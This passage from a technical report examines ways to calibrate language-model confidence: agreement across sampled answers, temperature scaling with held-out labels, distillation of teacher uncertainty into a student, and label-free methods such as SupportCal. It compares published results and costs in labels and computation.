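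Agreement measures how consistent a model is, not how often it is right, so a model that gives the same wrong date in all 20 responses has a confidence of 1.

### How well agreement matches accuracy

Zhao and colleagues claim that agreement is nevertheless well calibrated once there are enough samples, and call this "Internal Alignment of Uncertainty". They tested eight models on 10,000 mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points by number of sampled solutions.

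| Model | Accuracy with 100 samples | ECE, 1 sample | ECE, 3 | ECE, 10 | ECE, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.2% | 82.0 | 39.9 | 29.3 | 25.1 |
| Llama3-1B | 20.9% | 85.3 | 33.7 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.2% | 76.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% | 68.5 | 24.8 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 56.0% | 52.8 | 23.5 | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4% | 51.7 | 21.9 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
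| Qwen3-4B | 66.3% | 45.5 | 16.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 44.5 | 16.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Part of the improvement comes from the measure itself. With a single sample, the most common answer's share is always 1, so confidence is 1 and the ECE equals the error rate. With a few samples, that share still tends to be too high, because the answer is the most common partly by luck. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Three samples split 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise, so the top answer's share averages 0.75. With 100 samples it averages 0.54, close to the true 0.5.

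More samples cannot remove the error caused by consistently wrong answers. With 100 samples, ECE fell below 10 points for six of the eight models but was still 11.7 for Llama3-1B and 25.1 for Gemma-3-1B. If Gemma was overconfident at every level of agreement, then on average about 47% of its samples agreed on the top answer, and that answer was right only 22% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the quality of these estimates hardly depends on the model. Their figures do not support this. The ECE of the worst model is seven times that of the best, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) with 100 samples ranges from 2.56 for Qwen3-8B to 9.28 for Gemma. A developer therefore can't assume that agreement is calibrated for a particular model without checking it on labelled questions.

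### Correcting agreement with held-out labels

The same labelled questions can be used to correct the score. Once a developer has reduced each written answer to a share and a verdict of right or wrong, the corrections described earlier work much as they do for multiple-choice confidence:

1. Sample $N$ responses to each held-out question and group the equal answers.
2. Record the share of the most common answer and whether that answer is right.
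3. Fit a rising curve from share to accuracy, using Platt scaling, isotonic regression or bins.
4. In use, sample $N$ responses to a new question and read the corrected confidence off the curve.

For example, suppose a developer samples 20 responses to each of 400 held-out questions and sorts the questions into three bins.

| Samples giving the top answer | Questions | Average share | Top answers that are right | Corrected confidence |
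|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 160 | 1.00 | 136 | 0.85 |
| 12 to 19 | 140 | 0.78 | 84 | 0.60 |
| Fewer than 12 | 100 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.20 |

Before correction the ECE is 17.3 points. The corrected confidences match the accuracy in each bin, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

The curve holds only for the sampling procedure used to fit it. A top share of 0.75 from four samples is weaker evidence than the same share from 100, so the developer has to keep $N$, the prompt and the sampling temperature the same. The correction also gives the same confidence to every question with the same share. In the example, the 24 unanimous answers that are wrong all get a confidence of 0.85.

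### Teaching a model to state the corrected confidence

Hager and colleagues combine a correction based on held-out data with further training, so that the model states its confidence in words after a single response. They call the method uncertainty distillation, but it depends on held-out labels, whereas this report uses "distillation" to mean copying a teacher's probabilities.

For each of 20,000 labelled calibration questions, they sampled 100 responses and grouped the equal answers. They then fitted an isotonic regression on all the distinct answers to map an answer's share of the responses to its probability of being right. They divided these corrected probabilities into five equal ranges, labelled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model on its own answers with the matching phrase added to each. For example, if answers with a share of 0.9 are right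 only 70% of the time, the model learns to write "high confidence" after them.

The labels also determine which answers go into the training data. Hager and colleagues always include right answers and, for their larger models, at most one wrong answer per question. Wrong answers give the model more examples of low confidence but can also teach it to make mistakes. In a smaller model, Instruct-T5, raising the limit from zero to two wrong answers per question improved AUROC, the measure of ranking, from 0.723 to 0.751 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.9%.

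The main tests used MMLU and SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Both are multiple-choice, although the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives AUROC.

| Model and dataset | Trained to state confidence | Average fragment probability | Asked for confidence, no training | Agreement in meaning, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.644 | 0.548 | 0.646 |
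| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.531 | 0.545 | 0.601 |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.587 | 0.667 |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.603 |

The trained models were best at ranking their answers in all four cases. Simply asking a model for its confidence worked badly. On SocialIQA, the untrained Llama model was right 68% of the time when it gave its lowest confidence and 65% of the time when it gave its highest.

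The training reduced accuracy from 61.3% to 53.2% for Llama on MMLU and by 1 to 4 points in the other three cases, compared with simply asking the same model for an answer and a confidence.

Hager and colleagues do not report ECE because the five phrases have no obvious numerical values. The probability ranges that the phrases stand for allow a loose check. Answers with "high" or "very high" confidence should be right between 60% and 100% of the time, and they were right between 76% and 83% of the time. This is consistent with good calibration, but the range is so wide that a badly calibrated model could also fall within it.

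The held-out correction raised Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. The correction is a rising curve, so it cannot reverse the order of two answers, but it can move them into different ranges. If most raw shares are above 0.8, nearly every answer gets the phrase "very high confidence" until the correction spreads them out. The correction changed AUROC by less than 0.01 for two smaller models whose agreement was already well calibrated.

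In another experiment, the calibration set was not really held out, because FLAN-T5's developers had already trained the model on questions from it. For this model, the correction slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.883 to 0.873, while the average fragment probability scored 0.892. Developers often don't know what data a large model was trained on, so they may calibrate it on questions from its training data without realizing it.

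The curve describes the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's answers and its accuracy, so the final model needs its own test on new labelled questions.

### Distilling agreement into one response

Zhao and colleagues use no correctness labels in the generative half of Dist2ill. The teacher is the model's agreement across many sampled solutions, instead of the Bayesian model they use for multiple-choice questions. They train the same model, as the student, to write several candidate answers in one response and give each a probability.

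The training data come from unlabelled questions. For each question, the procedure samples $N$ solutions, puts the final answers into a standard form and counts them. It keeps the $K$ most common answers and combines the rest into a category called "others". For example, if 11 of 20 solutions give the answer 12, five give 15, two give 9 and the remaining two give two different answers, then with $K = 3$ the target probabilities are 0.55 for 12, 0.25 for 15, 0.10 for 9 and 0.10 for "others".

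The student learns to write these candidates in order, each with one of the sampled solutions that led to it and then a special marker. A small output head, which is an extra network attached to the model, reads the internal activations at the markers and produces the probabilities. Training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_t\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\pi_k\log q_k\right),$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the written response, $\pi_k$ is the target probability of candidate $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's. The weight $\lambda_t$ starts low and rises, so the student learns to write the candidates in the right format before it has to match their probabilities.

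#### Results on mathematics

The tests used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are harder. The table gives the ECE of the top answer in percentage points.

| Source of confidence | Model calls | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
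| One chain of thought, treated as certain | 1 | 16.40 | 83.33 | 15.40 | 76.77 |
| Model asked to list answers and probabilities | 1 | 39.92 | 87.46 | 20.21 | 74.04 |
| Distilled student | 1 | 8.97 | 40.21 | 8.13 | 28.11 |
| Agreement among 3 samples | 3 | 9.61 | 43.45 | 9.54 | 34.13 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 100 | 3.15 | 19.50 | 4.31 | 11.93 |

On MATH-500, the student's ECE is a little over half that of a single chain of thought, which is a written solution followed by an answer. But the chain of thought is a weak baseline, because its ECE is just its error rate. With some held-out labels, a developer could bring that ECE close to zero by giving all of Qwen3-4B's chain-of-thought answers a confidence of 0.84. The experiment doesn't include AUROC, so it is unclear how well the student's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

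The student also became slightly less accurate on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B got 83.6% of the problems right with one chain of thought, while the student's three candidates included the right answer for 79.8%. On average, the three candidates contained about 1.5 different answers per problem.

Calibration on AIME remains poor. The 4-billion-parameter student had a right answer among its candidates on only 11 of the 60 problems, or 18.3%. With an ECE of 40.21 points, its average confidence in its top answer could have been as high as 59%. Agreement among 100 samples was much better calibrated but still had an ECE of 19.50, so a perfect copy of it would also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on questions so hard that none of the sampled solutions is valid.

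NLL is little help here. A single chain of thought with 83.6% accuracy has an NLL of 3.02, so each problem it gets wrong adds about 18.4 to the sum. At that rate, a student that misses the right answer on 20.2% of problems should have an NLL of at least 3.7, but the reported figure is 2.47. That figure may include credit for the probability the student puts on "others".

#### Targets from only three solutions

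The argument for distilling agreement is that agreement is well calibrated when many solutions are sampled, but Zhao and colleagues report sampling only three per training question. An answer's target can then be only 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and "others" never gets any probability if the student can list three candidates. The top answer's target is also too high on average. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, the student would learn to give whichever answer it wrote first a confidence of about 0.75.

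The results fit this explanation. The 4-billion-parameter student's ECE is close to the ECE of agreement among three samples on both MATH-500 (8.97 for the student and 9.61 for agreement) and AIME (40.21 and 43.45), and far from the ECE of agreement among 100 samples. Training the student on targets from 100 solutions per question might therefore improve its calibration considerably. The experiments do not test this training, which would have to be done only once, before the student is in use.

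### Predicting how much the answers will vary

A student can predict how much the answers will vary without writing them. Phillips, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the language model's internal activations at the last token of the question, leaving the language model itself unchanged (*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026).

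For each training question they sampled 32 answers and used a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. This avoids having to decide which answers are the same. The student predicts the distribution $q$ of the embeddings $\mathbf{z}$ as a mixture of normal distributions, and its uncertainty is

$$H_2 = -\log\int q(\mathbf{z})^2\,d\mathbf{z}.$$

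This is low when the predicted answers cluster around one meaning and high when they spread out.

The experiments covered seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Phillips and colleagues trained each student on 4,000 questions, without correctness labels, and tested it on 1,000 others. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from MMLU questions that make sense without their answer options. A separate language model judged which answers were right. The table gives average AUROC. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

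| Method | Correctness labels in training | Answers sampled in use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the embeddings (teacher) | No | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Distilled student | No | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | No | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained to predict correctness | Yes | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |

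The student did about as well as its teacher on TriviaQA and slightly worse on MMLU. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the student can sometimes beat the teacher because it smooths its estimates across similar questions. If all 32 samples give the same wrong answer, the teacher's uncertainty estimate is zero, while the student may have learned that answers to such questions usually vary. But the probe trained on correctness labels did better than the student on both datasets.

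The student can also score a particular answer by how likely its embedding is under the predicted distribution. This score is good at detecting answers that belong to a different question but poor at detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62.

None of these scores is a calibrated confidence. $H_2$ is not limited to the range from 0 to 1, and a value of 3 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. A developer could convert it to a confidence with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, but that would again require held-out labels.

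Phillips and colleagues recommend using a held-out validation set to check that the student's uncertainty follows the teacher's. This check needs new questions and sampled answers, but no correctness labels. It matters because the students that copied their teachers poorly also tended to be worse at predicting mistakes.

### Predicting confidence before the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trains a student to predict the confidence a model will have after it answers. The teacher is a linear probe trained on correctness labels. It outputs a probability, using the model's activations after the model has written an answer and been asked how likely that answer is to be right. The student is a linear regression trained to predict the teacher's probability from the model's activations before it answers.

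This method marks each written answer right or wrong, so it does not have to compare wordings, but it needs labelled answers. Those labels serve the same purpose as a held-out set, since they show how often an already trained language model is right. The description of the procedure suggests that the student learns from the same questions used to train the probe. If so, the student's targets may be somewhat overconfident.

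The experiments used five open models and nine datasets, with 60% of 1,800 examples for training and 40% for testing. The table compares the student with the teacher and with a probe that uses the same early activations as the student but is trained directly on the labels. All figures are AUROC.

| Subject | Probe before the answer | Distilled student | Teacher, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
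| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Based on these averages, distillation closes 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap between the two probes. Kale gives 66%, 59% and 32%, which may be averages of the percentages for individual models. On factual questions, ECE was 16.1 points for the early probe, 13.3 for the student and 10.4 for the teacher, so the student was better calibrated than the early probe but still had a large error.

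Kale also reports that a student trained on only 25 examples is better calibrated than an early probe trained on 25 labels. But the student's targets come from a teacher trained on the full training split of about 1,000 labelled answers, so the student benefits from those labels too, and the result does not show that 25 labels are enough.

Students still outperformed early probes when the test questions came from a different dataset on the same subject, though only slightly in mathematics. They did much worse when the subject changed, for example from factual recall to mathematics.

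## What does each approach cost in labels and computation?

Temperature scaling requires holding some labelled examples out of training. Distillation can train on those examples, but developers still need held-out labels to choose some settings and check the result. On a small dataset, distillation also needs roughly ten times as much computation before the model is ready. Once ready, both models answer each question in one pass.

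### A budget for 640 labelled questions

Suppose a developer has the 640 labelled questions of Winogrande-small and wants to fine-tune a model with LoRA. For temperature scaling, they hold back 128 questions and train on the other 512. For distillation, they train a BLoB teacher on all 640, average its predictions over 100 samples of its weights for each question, and train the student for 10,000 steps of 16 questions each, as Zhao and colleagues did. In the table, the ordinary model and the teacher each train for 5,000 steps of four questions, the default used by Samplawski and colleagues. The training counts include repeated uses of the same question.

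| | Temperature scaling | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for training | 512 | 640 |
| Held-out labels for the correction | 128 | 0 |
| Training passes, ordinary model or teacher | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passes without training | 128 | 64,000 |
| Training passes, student | – | 160,000 |
| Passes per question in use | 1 | 1 |

A training pass takes more computation than running the model, because it also works backwards through the layers to find how each LoRA weight affects the loss. With the original weights frozen, this backward step takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a training pass equals roughly two forward passes. Temperature scaling takes the equivalent of about 40,000 forward passes, nearly all of them for fine-tuning. Distillation takes about 424,000, three quarters of them for training the student.

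Paraphrasing every question doubles the number of teacher passes and raises the total to about 488,000. It also takes 640 requests to a second language model.

This budget assumes that the developer saves the teacher's averages. Drawing 100 new samples every time the student sees a question would take 16 million passes. The training algorithm of Nemani and colleagues queries the teacher again for every batch, but the developer could save one number per option instead. This is enough because their Dirichlet loss depends on the teacher's samples only through the average logarithm of each option's probability.

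Samplawski and colleagues report that a typical training run takes 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, the extra work for distillation would take between about 50 minutes and a little over three hours. Based on Yang and colleagues' older measurement of 2.3 hours for 40,000 training passes, training the student alone would take about nine hours. Distillation requires about 3,000 extra forward passes for each of the 128 labels it lets the developer keep in the training set. That may be worthwhile if a radiologist has to supply the labels, but not if anyone can label a question in a few seconds.

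Shorter student training might be enough. Nemani and colleagues' student models stopped training after an average of one to five passes over the training set with the BayesPE teacher, and 14 to 46 with Laplace-LoRA. On the 10,000 Yahoo questions, the student processed 10,000 questions with BayesPE and up to 460,000 with Laplace-LoRA, counting repeats. When teacher and student share the same underlying model, the student can also start from the teacher's LoRA weights, so it has less to learn.

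### Speed and memory in use

Distillation has no speed advantage over temperature scaling. Both the distilled student and a temperature-scaled model answer a question in one pass, and dividing a few logits by a number adds almost no computation. Zhao and colleagues describe their student as ten times faster than Bayesian methods that average ten samples per question.

Even compared with its own teacher, the student saves computation only after it has answered many questions. In the budget above, producing the targets and training the student took 384,000 forward passes, and the student then saves nine passes per question. The savings make up for the initial computation after about 43,000 questions, or 50,000 with paraphrases. A busy online service would reach that number quickly, but a hospital that classifies a few thousand scans a year might do better to run the teacher.

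Nemani and colleagues measured how long their BayesPE teacher and Dirichlet student took to classify texts. The softmax student took almost the same time as the Dirichlet student.

| Dataset | Teacher (seconds) | Student (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4,336 | 252 | 17 times |
| SST2 | 577 | 42 | 14 times |
| YouTube | 386 | 35 | 11 times |
| Yahoo | 9,852 | 268 | 37 times |

BayesPE runs the model once for each of about 10 to 20 prompts, so one would expect the smaller speed-ups from running it only once. The Yahoo speed-up is too large for this to be the only cause. Differences in prompt length or in how the programs group the texts might explain the rest.

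Nemani and colleagues expect to save even more time with Laplace-LoRA, because it may need hundreds or thousands of samples, but they report no times for it. In Yang and colleagues' version, the samples are only sets of logits, so drawing thousands takes little computation and does not require thousands of passes through the language model.

Samplawski and colleagues measured speed and peak memory for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using batches of four Winogrande questions. Ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling were much faster than the methods that average ten samples. The sampling methods did not differ significantly in speed, since each runs the whole network ten times.

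Nearly all the methods had the same peak memory because they process samples one at a time. The exception was Laplace-LoRA, whose memory use grew steeply with model size. It was also slower than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it does not repeat the full pass. It has to compute how each logit changes with the LoRA weights to find the spread of the logits, which probably explains the extra memory and time.

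These benchmarks did not include a distilled student. Since the student is an ordinary LoRA model, its speed and memory should match those of the temperature-scaled model. An ensemble of ten LoRA models needs ten training runs but little extra storage. At two bytes per weight, ten sets of 6 million LoRA weights take up 120 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model.

### Where distillation still uses held-out labels

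The distillation loss uses the teacher's probabilities, but developers may need labels to build the teacher or choose other settings. The table shows which data researchers used for several of these choices.

| Method | Choice | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Temperature | Held-out labels |
| BayesPE | Weight of each prompt | Held-out labels |
| Bayesian-LoRA | When to stop training | Held-out labels |
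| TFB, as tested by Samplawski and colleagues | Amount of noise | Training labels |
| Laplace-LoRA without a validation set | Width of the prior | Training labels |
| Students of Nemani and colleagues | When to stop training | Training labels |

#### BayesPE

In Nemani and colleagues' description, BayesPE gives its $N$ prompts the weights that maximize

$$H(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of prompt $i$, and $L_i$ is that prompt's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the held-out questions. The sum is small when the prompts with the most weight give the true answers high probabilities. The entropy of the weights, $H(w)$, discourages relying on a single prompt.

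The best weight for each prompt is then proportional to $e^{-L_i}$. Two prompts with NLLs of 0.2 and 0.5 would get weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

BayesPE learns only 10 to 20 weights, so a small validation set may be enough, and it needs no training labels. But it is less accurate. On Yahoo questions, BayesPE was 59.3% accurate, compared with 71.7% for Laplace-LoRA. Their students showed a similar difference, at about 61% and 73%.

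The held-out labels also affect the student's input, because Nemani and colleagues give the student only the prompt with the highest weight. That prompt did not give the Dirichlet student its best calibration on YouTube comments, but finding a better one also requires labels.

#### Training-Free Bayesianization

Before it adds noise to a trained LoRA model, Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) splits the matrix $B$ into separate directions with strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, using a singular value decomposition:

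$$B = U\,\text{diag}(s)\,V^{\top}, \qquad A' = V^{\top}A, \qquad B' = U\,\text{diag}(s).$$

The product $B'A'$ equals $BA$, so the model's answers stay the same. TFB then adds noise to each row of $A'$ in inverse proportion to the strength of its direction. Multiplying by $B'$ cancels the differences in noise between rows, so a single number, $\sigma_q$, sets the amount of noise in every direction.

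A binary search chooses $\sigma_q$ by measuring the NLL on an anchor set of examples. Samplawski and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.2 and allowed the NLL to change by only 0.3%. They used the training set as the anchor set, so they needed no held-out labels, but this did little to correct the overconfidence on Winogrande-small.

A held-out anchor set would show how the noise affects new questions. The developer could then choose the noise level with the lowest NLL, rather than the highest level that leaves the NLL nearly unchanged. But the anchor set's labels would serve the same purpose as labels for temperature scaling.

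The search also takes 51,200 forward passes, slightly more than the ordinary fine-tuning run in the budget. Narrowing the range to a width below 0.001 takes eight halvings, and each halving uses ten samples for each of 640 questions.

#### Learning rates and training length

The developer also has to choose a learning rate and a number of training steps. Zhao and colleagues trained their student for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000275. A developer can test such settings without labels by measuring how closely the student matches the teacher on held-out questions, though this doesn't check whether the teacher is right.

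Held-out labels matter more for choosing the teacher's settings, such as its training length and how strongly BLoB penalizes movement away from the prior, because a teacher's overconfidence may not show up on the training labels.

Copying published settings avoids a new search, but other researchers may have used labelled data to choose them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used labelled test questions to compare loss functions and measure how much paraphrases helped, so developers who adopt the better options benefit from those labels.

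Published settings may also fail on another model. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and Laplace-LoRA became severely underconfident on ARC-Challenge. The settings may not have been the cause, but detecting the failure required labelled test questions.

### Labels for checking the result

A developer can train a student without held-out labels, but checking whether its confidence is reliable still requires labelled questions that neither the teacher nor the student has trained on. Temperature scaling needs a test set too, so distillation saves only the labels for fitting the temperature.

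With few labels, even this check is rough. For a model with 80% accuracy, 128 test questions give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the overconfidence of ordinary fine-tuning on Winogrande-small, but not to distinguish a student's calibration error of two points from one of four.

If the check reveals a large error, the developer can use the same labels to fit a temperature, but then needs a new way to test the corrected model. One option is to split the 128 questions into halves, fit a temperature on each half, and test it on the other. The average of the two results estimates how well the correction works, and the developer can fit the final temperature on all 128 questions. Each fit uses the same saved logits, so this requires no extra training. The tested temperatures are each fitted on only 64 labels, so the final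 one should be slightly more precise.

### Using unlabelled questions instead

Developers who have many questions but no answers to them can use SupportCal, a method from Luo and colleagues. It fits a temperature by comparing a post-trained model, which is trained further to follow instructions, with the pretrained model it came from. An earlier method, DACA, discards questions on which the two models disagree. A separate group, Beier Luo, Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues, introduced it in 2025.

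SupportCal gives each disagreement a weight between zero and one. On question $n$, the weight is

$$w_n = u_n c_n, \qquad u_n = \frac{p_n(\text{post-trained model's answer})}{\max_k p_n(k)}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the pretrained model's distribution, and $c_n$ is the average of the same ratio for several other pretrained models. If the pretrained model assigns probability 0.40 to its most likely answer and 0.30 to the post-trained model's answer, then $u_n$ is 0.75. If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, $u_n$ is 0.06 and the question has little weight.

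#### How the weights change the temperature

Suppose the post-trained model answers ten two-option questions, each with a logit margin of 4. The pretrained model assigns the post-trained model's answer a probability of 0.8 on seven questions and 0.3 on the other three. The best temperature makes the post-trained model's confidence equal to the average of these ten probabilities.

| Treatment of the three disagreements | Weight of each | Temperature | Confidence |
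|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 | 6.46 | 0.65 |
| SupportCal, with $c_n$ = 0.5 | 0.21 | 3.50 | 0.76 |
| Discarded, as in DACA | 0 | 2.89 | 0.80 |

Discarding the disagreements may leave the model overconfident because questions on which two models agree are probably easier than average. Giving the disagreements full weight treats the pretrained model as right about them, even though further training may have corrected its mistakes. SupportCal falls between the two, but its calculation doesn't measure how often the post-trained model is right.

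#### Results

The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. SupportCal's figures are for the better of two settings for the number of additional models, although the choice made little difference.

| Dataset | Models tested | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 12 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| MathQA (mathematics questions) | 7 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
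| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 6 | 16.6 | 15.1 |

SupportCal was better on average on all three datasets, but the improvement was uneven. On MathQA, Yi-1.5-9B accounted for more than half of the total improvement. Its ECE fell from 19.8 to 11.3 points, while three of the other six models improved by less than half a point.

Both methods did badly on tweets. SupportCal left every model with an ECE above 11 points, so developers can't assume that its results on exam questions will carry over to another task.

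The additional pretrained models also reduce calibration error in some cases. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, weighting the disagreements by $u_n$ alone gave an ECE of 8.4 points, worse than DACA's 6.1. Including $c_n$ lowered the ECE to 6.1, the same as DACA's.

Luo and colleagues did not test a temperature fitted on labels, so we can only compare the two approaches roughly, using sampling error. If a model is right half the time, a developer with 100 labels can measure its accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points. That is similar to SupportCal's average ECE on MedMCQA, though the comparison assumes that a single temperature suits the model. A label-free method is therefore most useful when even 100 labels are hard to get.

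#### Costs and assumptions

SupportCal needs no labels, but it needs other models. For the smaller post-trained models, Luo and colleagues used a pool of up to nine pretrained models, including the model's own predecessor, so each calibration question required up to ten forward passes. They then scored every combination of two or four additional models. This search is unnecessary because a combination's score is the average of its members' scores, so it is enough to pick the highest-scoring models individually. After calibration, the corrected model again needs one forward pass per question.

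Both methods also need a well-calibrated predecessor, and the small fine-tuning jobs in most distillation experiments may not have one. In tests by Samplawski and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had close to chance accuracy on Winogrande before fine-tuning and was badly overconfident. Copying its confidence would pass on a large calibration error, and its answers would be little help in deciding which disagreements to count.

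### Distilling first and then fitting a temperature

The two approaches can also work together. The teacher's averaged predictions can teach the student which questions deserve less confidence, and a temperature can then correct its overall level of confidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold back a small labelled set before training the teacher.
2. Train the teacher and the student on the remaining examples.
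3. Run the student once on each held-out question and fit one temperature.
4. Divide the student's logits by that temperature in use.

The teacher must not train on the held-out labels, because it can memorize them and pass them to the student through its targets. The student will then appear more accurate on the held-out questions than it is on new ones. Paraphrases of held-out questions should stay out of training too.

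The cleanest option is to hold the questions out of the student's training too. A student trained on them with targets from a teacher that had never seen their labels could not memorize the true answers. But it might match the teacher more closely on those questions than on new ones, which could distort the fitted temperature.

On Winogrande-small, Zhao and colleagues' student model was right 77.6% of the time, with an estimated average confidence of about 87%. If every answer had that confidence, a temperature of about 1.5 would correct it. With 128 held-out labels, the range within one standard error is 1.3 to 1.8, so the correction would very likely help. This calculation ignores any accuracy lost by training on 512 questions instead of 640.

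Fitting a temperature is less certain to help when the student is already well calibrated. The next table shows how many held-out labels are needed to bring the standard error of the measured accuracy down to the student's ECE. With fewer labels, fitting could easily add more error than it removes.

| Dataset | Student's ECE (percentage points) | Held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 9.24 | 20 |
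| ARC-Easy | 4.49 | 39 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.76 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.55 | 160 |
| BoolQ | 2.34 | 163 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2.37 | 248 |

These are minimum figures for a worthwhile correction, because some of the student's ECE comes from sampling error in the test itself and some may come from errors that a single temperature cannot fix. Zhao and colleagues did not fit a temperature to the student in their multiple-choice experiments, so those experiments do not directly measure the benefit of doing so.

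Distilling a model and then correcting its confidence with held-out labels takes about ten times as much computation as using the same labels to correct an ordinary fine-tuned model. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the distilled model is more accurate or better at separating easy questions from hard ones, since a temperature can correct the overall level of confidence in either model. To test this, a developer could fit a temperature to each model on the same held-out questions and compare their accuracy and NLL on new ones.
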